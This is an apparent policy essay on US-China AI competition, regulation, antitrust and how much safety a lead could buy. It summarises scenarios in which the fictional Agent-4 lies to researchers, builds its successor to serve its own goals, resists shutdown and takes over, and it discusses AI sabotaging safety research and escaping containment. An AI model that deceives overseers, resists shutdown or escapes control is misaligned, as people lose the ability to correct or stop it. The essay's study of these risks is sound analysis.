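American companies and their allies used China as an argument against regulation long before the current race. Navigating AI Risks gives several examples. When Congress was considering privacy rules, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg warned that Americans could fall behind Chinese competitors in areas like facial recognition. In 2021 a trade association whose members included Google, Amazon and Apple made a similar argument against antitrust bills. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wanted to wait until something bad happened before regulating AI, because China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". Since the same argument works equally well against privacy, antitrust and AI safety bills, it probably doesn't depend on how many months ahead the United States is.

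California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, came closer than any federal measure to making companies spend time on safety. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have barred developers from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a letter that federal rules, not state ones, should protect "America's AI edge". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September for a different reason. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky.

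Competition with China was a bigger part of the argument for overriding state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and Senator Ted Cruz, the measure's main supporter in the Senate, presented it as a way to beat China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In November, Trump wrote that China would easily catch up unless a single federal standard replaced 50 state ones. In a December executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

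Several states have passed laws anyway. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which according to Morrison Foerster is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Amodei writes that Anthropic supported all three laws.

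These laws help outsiders see what a company is doing, but they don't make the company wait. New York can fine a company at most $1 million for a first violation, which Anthropic would earn in about eight minutes at the rate Kahn reported in August 2026.

The size of the lead doesn't explain well which bills became law. The more demanding California bill failed in 2024, when China seemed far behind, and the milder one became law in 2025, after R1 had made the gap look small. Newsom seems to have responded to what the bills required rather than to China's progress.

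### The June 2026 orders

The federal government came closest to stopping a frontier model in June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown how well AI could find flaws in software. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for government review. The review would take place up to 30 days before a company released a model to trusted partners, according to *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Even if every company had stopped all work for those 30 days, the pause would have used only about a ninth of a nine-month lead. In practice the order affected only releases, and research could continue.

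Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. According to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington institute that favors tighter chip controls, Anthropic did so without submitting the model for review. On June 12 the Commerce Department told the company to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

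In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call this the first use of American export controls on an AI model instead of chips. They report that the government's stated reason was a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. FDD describes the restrictions as a response to the skipped review, and both reasons may have contributed. The department lifted the restrictions after about three weeks of talks with the company.

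Days earlier, Amodei had asked Congress to give the government power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described Anthropic's proposals as going far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington. The administration nevertheless went on to block a model for the first time, and the model was Anthropic's.

But the government restricted people by nationality. An American who found the way around the safeguards could have used it as easily as a foreigner, so the order did more to keep a capability from other countries than to make the model safe. It also covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that as much as 70 percent of the technical staff at leading companies is foreign-born, though many of them have probably since become citizens. If the order slowed Anthropic's research for three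 weeks, the company lost up to a third of a two-month lead over an American rival.

China's response suggests that Beijing may be willing to restrain its own companies. FDD cites a Reuters report from July that China's commerce ministry was considering export controls on Chinese models, with closer monitoring of the most capable ones. Like the American order, these controls would limit who could use a model, but not how fast a company could build the next one.

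### The September summit and the accord

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on September 12, 2026, and other technology leaders, including Altman and Musk, agreed with him. President Trump responded publicly the next day, as Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He accepted that there could be guardrails but named none, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces". He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

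Biden's officials held talks on AI with China in Geneva in 2024, and later that year Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold their first AI talks under Trump. When Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, they agreed to establish an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts told CBS that such working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

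A hotline like this could be valuable if a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese computers and the Chinese government had to decide whether it was under attack. It slows neither country down, so the United States gave up none of its lead to get it.

Trump ruled out anything more ambitious the day after Xi's visit ended. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters, according to Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026). He added that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming and said the country would not be "putting on brakes". Three days later he also objected that joint action could leak American secrets to China, according to 观察者网's *特朗普泼脏水* (2026), a Chinese account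 of reporting by the South China Morning Post.

Amodei and Trump agree that the United States is ahead, but Amodei thinks the lead allows the country to slow down, while Trump sees it as something the country could lose. Trump's view resembles the position of the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, who gains from every further step ahead.

On September 29, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, and Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an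 independent board committee should oversee the whole system. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does not limit how fast a company may develop AI. It mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets this as leaving room for tougher federal rules. Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as complete.

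Trump held to his position at his next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen in November. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), he objected that rules might hold innovation back, and Xi argued that people must stay in control of AI. Xi gives up little by taking this position, since the country that is behind gains if the one ahead slows down. His offer could still be sincere, because the same incentive would make China more willing to sign a real agreement.

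### The antitrust obstacle

If the government won't set a common pace, the companies could try to agree on one, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay products clearly restrains trade.

Good intentions are a weak defense against an antitrust charge. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that a defendant cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be making much the same claim. Courts also have reason to suspect industries that coordinate on technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers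 of conspiring to hold back smog-reducing equipment, and the carmakers settled.

Within a week of Amodei's essay, on September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that includes xAI, the Associated Press reported. They claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs may find this hard to prove, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behavior by competitors is not enough without evidence of an actual agreement. But the suit may still make companies' lawyers more cautious about letting executives discuss timing with rivals.

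The law lets each company pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did that summer. Companies may also ask Congress together for a law that slows them all, because the courts protect joint lobbying. But companies can't safely promise each other to wait.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks on safety, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The president may already have a suitable tool in the Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting rules. The act also lets a president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies in the interest of national defense, and it gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. Federal officials used this power in 2020 to let competitors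 coordinate supplies of masks and other medical goods. Trump would first have to find that AI posed a direct threat to national defense, which would be hard to reconcile with his calling the danger a hoax.

### Extending the lead or affording modest rules

The federal record supports two readings. One is that the government has tried to extend its lead, and safety measures have survived only where they caused no delay. The other is that the lead has made modest rules politically possible, because officials could support reporting, testing and audits without fearing that China would overtake the US.

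| Date | How the lead over China looked | What government did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Wide | Biden required reports on the largest models |
| September 2024 | Wide | California's governor vetoed SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | Suddenly narrow | Trump revoked the Biden order, as promised in 2024 |
| September 2025 | Several months | California adopted SB 53 |
| June 2026 | Several months | Trump set up voluntary reviews and briefly barred foreigners from two models |
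| September 2026 | "By a lot", according to Trump | Six companies signed a voluntary accord |

The first row is the best evidence for the second reading, because the Biden administration widened the lead and regulated in the same month. Some of the later steps could also support that reading, since an administration that feared imminent defeat might not have asked for 30 days of testing or an outside auditor.

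But the people who made these decisions seldom said that the lead allowed them to regulate. Trump cited it as a reason not to. In July 2026, IANS's *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI* (2026) reported him saying that the country was well ahead and had to expand its energy supply quickly to stay there. House Speaker Mike Johnson told Fox Business in September that "we'll lose the race to China" if Congress hyper-regulated. Officials made the same argument when the lead looked narrow and when it looked wide, which suggests that they would keep making it if the lead grew by a few months.

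Public opinion doesn't explain the reluctance either. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll that KSL cites, 55 percent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development. A bipartisan effort in the Senate had stalled, and Cruz hoped to return to it after the November elections.

Countries without a lead have also regulated AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that China requires a security assessment before any public release of a generative AI service, and that more than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025. The European Union, which has almost no frontier companies, has binding rules for the most capable models. The comparison with the United States is imperfect, because Chinese reviewers look largely at political content and Europe has little frontier development of its own to slow down. But both cases show that a government can regulate AI without being ahead, so the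 American lead may have had little to do with the modest rules the United States adopted.

The first reading therefore fits the federal government better. Its 2026 measures followed visible danger more closely than they followed any change in the lead. The June review came after Mythos Preview, and the accord came after the attacks by AI agents. AI companies followed the same pattern when they paused training that summer.

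A change in the lead without a new incident would be a better test. The chip rule of November 2026 could lengthen the lead during 2027, when Democrats will control both houses of Congress. The second reading will gain support if lawmakers pass binding rules and defend them by saying that China is too far behind to take advantage. If the lead grows and lawmakers again talk only about keeping it, the first reading will gain support. Their stated reasons matter as much as their votes, because a new majority might regulate AI regardless of what China was doing.

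A vote on a rule that would slow American companies down would also help answer the question. Amodei's proposed waiting period is such a rule, because it would keep every American company from using its newest model in research for 60 to 90 days. A senator who supports publishing safety frameworks but opposes the waiting period because of China is willing to regulate only if doing so doesn't reduce the US lead.

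A Chinese company could also catch up. If the US government responded by dropping its pre-release reviews and pressing the states to suspend their audits, that would be strong evidence that the lead had made the rules possible, even though nobody had said so at the time.

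## How much safety the available months could buy

Slowing down makes AI safer only if researchers can use the extra time well. Nobody can yet test this on systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so the evidence is limited to scenarios and forecasts. Most of them come from the AI Futures Project, which wants AI development to go much more slowly. Its estimates suggest that about a year of well-used delay could cut the risk of an AI takeover by almost half, leaving a risk that is still very large. Ordinary precautions such as testing and audits take far less than a year and fit easily within the current lead.

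### The two endings of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, the fictional American company OpenBrain builds Agent-4, a system that does AI research much faster than people can. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 has lied to them and is designing its successor to serve its own goals. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), decision-makers then choose whether to slow down or race, knowing that the evidence against Agent-4 is speculative and that China is only months behind.

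In one ending they race, and the government uses the AI throughout the military and in policymaking. The AI persuades people to rely on it increasingly until they can no longer shut it down, and it eventually wipes out humanity. In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers, and builds new models whose reasoning people can read. The president also moves computing power from other American companies to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. That lets OpenBrain use up its lead on safety work without losing the race to China.

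The good ending therefore needs more than a lead over China. The government also has to remove OpenBrain's American competitors, and a few months of work have to be enough to align the new models. AI 2027 calls its own assumptions about alignment optimistic.

AI Futures Project's later version of the scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), is closer to the real industry. OpenBrain has two American rivals, each only one month behind. Agent-4 also resists being shut down, which the group considers plausible for an AI that capable and that misaligned. A leader that waits for clear evidence of danger may have only one month to spend, and the AI may stop it from using that month as planned.

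### Four plans and the time each allows

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, sorts possible futures into Plans A to D by how much time those in charge are willing to give up for safety. The AI Futures Project uses the same letters, and the definitions below roughly follow Marsh's guest post for the group, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. The range for Plan C comes from *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project.

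| Plan | Who slows down | Time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, under an agreement each can verify | About ten years |
| B | The US government, without an agreement | A lead of at least one year |
| C | The leading company, with little government help | Most of a lead of 1 to 12 months |
| D | Nobody, though a few employees work on the risks | Almost none |

Amodei's argument to ChinaTalk about a two-year lead and six months of caution fits Plan B. Marsh describes that plan as building a large American lead, using it to develop the most capable AI that people can still control, and then using up the lead while that AI does alignment research. Marsh expects Plan A to at least halve the risk of a takeover compared with Plan B, and considers Plans C and D worse than B. When the post came out in 2025, Marsh thought C or D was the most likely and A the least likely.

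Chip controls clearly help with Plan B. They help with Plan C only if the leading company's closest rival is Chinese, and they do little for Plan D, because the leader in that scenario wouldn't use extra time for safety. They could hinder Plan A, because a longer lead might make the US government less interested in a deal that China wants. Marsh reports that opinions on export controls vary within the AI Futures Project.

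### Plan B in AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040 through an agreement with China. It also explores what might happen without that agreement. In those scenarios, "burn the lead" is now Plan C, a pause of a few months during the most dangerous period, and Plan B has become a campaign to slow China down.

As Lifland summarizes this newer Plan B, American developers would go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States worked to hold China back. In the scenario, the government merges the country's AI projects into one under the president's control, and cyberattacks on Chinese data centers escalate toward physical sabotage. China is nevertheless close to superintelligence by 2031, and the president has to choose between going to war and handing control to AI systems that may not be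 safe. The scenario recommends that the president refuse both and seek an agreement.

Export controls are much milder than sabotage, and a government can use them without resorting to sabotage. But both are meant to slow a rival, and a government that relied on its lead for safety would have a reason to try harsher measures whenever the lead shrank. Plan B uses an American lead to allow caution at home, but it increasingly risks war.

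### One long pause near the end

A company following Plan C has much less time, so the timing of its pause matters. Greenblatt and Larsen recommend continuing until AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research if people could trust it. The company then pauses and spends most of its remaining lead on making the AI trustworthy. It saves the rest because the AI will need time to work carefully after it takes over the research.

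They prefer a late pause because AI can do more of the safety work by then, and because researchers can study the kind of system they are worried about. If AI assistants made safety research five times as productive, a three-month pause would produce as much research as 15 months at today's pace. The real multiple might be much lower. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to become the bottleneck, since people have to check the AI's research before relying on it.

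AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also favors slowing down late, when each month is more dangerous, but points out that a planned late slowdown may never happen. The government could change its mind, or people could argue for so long about whether AI had reached the threshold that it passed more dangerous ones. Outsiders also can't distinguish a company that intends to stop from one that doesn't until the pause begins, because both are racing until then.

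Greenblatt and Larsen say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, even if everything goes as planned. They present the plan as the best use of too little time, and they expect real companies to do something less sensible.

They also consider a company that pauses, lets a rival overtake it, and gives its safety research to the new leader. This would free all the company's resources for safety and show governments that it was serious. But the new leader might not use the research, and Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that a chief executive would agree to fall behind.

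### What a waiting period or a late training run changes

The day after Amodei's second essay on pacing, Lifland's group published estimates of how much the essay's measures would delay two AI milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work, and the second is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
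|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | The same |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The pretraining delay achieves so little because the company's other research continues. A company that postpones its largest training run for six weeks can still use its researchers, chips and existing models to find better training methods, prepare better data and improve those models through reinforcement learning. When the postponed run starts, it benefits from six more weeks of research, so the resulting model makes up most of the lost time. The group estimates that only about a twentieth of the six weeks remains as a delay, although it thinks its modelling slightly underestimates the effect.

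A waiting period has a larger effect for its length because it delays the feedback that makes AI research accelerate. Suppose each new model would double the speed of research. A company that has to keep using the previous model for 14 days does work that would have taken seven days with the new one, so it loses seven days. Over four models in a row, it loses 28 days. If each new model speeds research up by only 10 percent, the company loses about five days over four waiting periods.

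The same reasoning explains why Lifland's estimates are lower than the 12 weeks Häggström got by adding up six 14-day waits. Research slows during a wait, but it doesn't stop. The reasoning also implies that the delay depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. People who doubt that this effect is large should expect a waiting period to delay AI less and to have smaller drawbacks.

The estimates rest on generous assumptions. For the 60-to-90-day period, Lifland assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Anthropic's experiment applies only to models that advance the frontier, so improvements between major models could escape it. All the figures are medians of wide distributions. They also depend on the AI Futures Project's own model of how research accelerates, which nobody can check against a case of full automation.

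If the estimates are roughly right, a company could keep up a 14-day waiting period alone, because it would lose only two to four weeks of a two-month lead over its nearest American rival. A 60- to 90-day period would eventually set it back by up to five months, which is more than that lead but less than a nine-month lead over China. A longer waiting period therefore needs a law that covers all the American companies, which is how Amodei proposed it.

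To gain more time, a government would have to restrict the whole research process. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The publication requirement is meant to discourage companies from disguising capability research as safety research, since they would have to share the results with their competitors. In a complete pause, all the compute would go to customers.

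The group also suggests allowing only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Besides slowing progress, this would delay when an AI could sabotage safety research or align the next model to itself. Two policies that delay the same milestone by the same number of months may therefore provide different amounts of safety.

### A year or two, or a decade

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much time alignment needs. Amodei expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly, while the AI Futures Project thinks making it very small would take many years. The group doesn't believe the field is that close to knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI on the research.

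Part of the disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. To illustrate how a regulator might set risk limits, the AI Futures Project supposes that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to surpassing top experts at virtually every mental task. In this example, racing through that period carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and careful regulation lowers the chance to about 40 percent without losing the lead to China. The group says the numbers are only illustrative and highly uncertain.

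A fall from 75 to 40 percent would fit both Amodei's claim that extra time could greatly reduce the risk and Lifland's claim that the risk would remain far from small. Amodei presumably starts from a much lower figure than 75 percent, since he believes that companies can build AI safely. Neither side can prove its estimate, because no one has yet aligned the kind of system they are discussing. Anthropic's head of alignment science said in September that the company had no plan yet, which gives some support to the longer estimate, because a field without a plan can hardly know that it will finish in a year.

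Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he would like to spread the development of superintelligence over about a decade instead of one year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains what the decade would be for. The United States and China would jointly raise the permitted level of AI until it matched top human experts, then stop. They would keep these systems in sealed, closely monitored data centers and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment. People would not have to trust the AIs fully, because the data centers would be built to hold them even if they wanted to escape. Nobody would build anything smarter until researchers were very sure of their methods, perhaps around 2040.

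Alexander also argues against taking much longer, because arms control agreements tend to break down and because chips and algorithms improve until small groups can build dangerous systems. The AI Futures Project estimates that China or the United States could hide about 1.5 percent of its chips from inspectors, and that a secret project using them would need somewhat more than ten years to produce a decisive military advantage.

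No lead over China comes close to a decade, and even Anthropic hopes for no more than two years. Strict chip controls might just provide the time Amodei thinks alignment needs, but the United States would have to use most or all of its lead. Even the longest lead the controls could secure would be several years shorter than Lifland thinks is necessary. Lifland's group would instead pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to show China that the United States wants an agreement. It would turn to Plan B only if negotiations failed.

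### The cost of ordinary precautions

Most safety rules that legislators have considered require far less than a year. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Alexander estimates the cost of complying with bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, including testing whether a model could help cause mass casualties.

He starts with METR and Apollo Research, nonprofits that do similar tests on budgets he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work, which is about a thousandth or less of the $25 billion to $75 billion he compares it with, the cost of training OpenAI's next major model. People at AI companies told him that paperwork, staff and delays would raise the share to about 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for possible future rules, such as those requiring outside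 audits and technology that reports the location of chips.

Alexander assumes that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, and that this is worth one to two years. A 2 percent increase in costs would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 times. His figures also imply a cost in time:

time lost = (1 to 2 years) × log₁₀(1 + extra cost)

| Policy | Extra cost or change in advantage | Lead lost |
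|---|---|---|
| Rules like SB 53, plus audits and chip location | 2% | 3 to 6 days |
| Monitoring like OpenAI's, if it covered all training | 20% | 1 to 2 months |
| Ten further rules, each costing 10% | 100% | 4 to 7 months |
| Large-scale chip sales to China | From 10 times to 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The measured lead is only seven or eight months, so Alexander probably overstates how much time a tenfold advantage gives. If so, every policy in the table would shorten the lead by less than shown, but their order would stay the same. He concludes that anyone worried about losing to China should care far more about chip sales than about safety rules.

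The second row shows how quickly an estimate of 1 or 2 percent can go out of date. Alexander wrote before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and the monitoring OpenAI introduced afterward uses ten times as much extra compute as all the rules he counted. Precautions will probably require more compute as models become more dangerous. A lead of several months could still be long enough for them, but a two-month lead over an American rival might not be, unless the rival had to take the same precautions.

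Alexander also thinks some safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they secure their models' weights, which may make theft harder, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle.

He supports both these inexpensive rules and the ten-year plan in *AI 2040*, which is consistent because they serve different purposes. Tests and reports help people notice that a model is dangerous, but they don't show how to build a safe one, which is what Lifland's group wants many years to work out.

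### How an American slowdown would slow China

Because Chinese developers copy American models and methods, an American slowdown would slow them too. The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely.

At the middle of that range, China would need 12 months to make six months' worth of progress, so each month of a complete American stop would shorten the American lead by only two weeks. The table shows how long a six-month lead would last if China depended on American work to different degrees. It assumes that China's pace falls in proportion to the American slowdown.

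| Fall in China's pace if US progress stops | Lead lasts if the US stops | Lead lasts at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months |
| All | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

The last row is the hopeful case in *America First*, a newsletter essay from 2026. If Chinese companies depend entirely on American models, the United States could slow AI development worldwide without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and gives a reason to doubt that the dependence is total: Chinese laboratories have invented several techniques that American ones now use. It proposes measuring what share of each new foreign model's abilities comes from publicly available American models. This would help Congress judge what the United States would lose by slowing down.

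China's dependence also affects when the United States should slow down. Greenblatt and Larsen call an early slowdown "basically free" if leaked American models and algorithms drive most Chinese progress. A late pause gives researchers better AI to work with, but by then China may have copied or stolen enough to continue by itself. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies are far from able to keep out foreign intelligence services. If they race to superhuman AI before fixing that, China could have the same AI almost immediately. Slowing down while they improve security might therefore leave them with a larger lead when it matters most.

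If American companies improved their security enough to prevent all copying and theft, China would progress more slowly whatever the United States did, and the lead would grow. But an American slowdown would no longer slow China too, so each month of it would shorten the lead by a full month.
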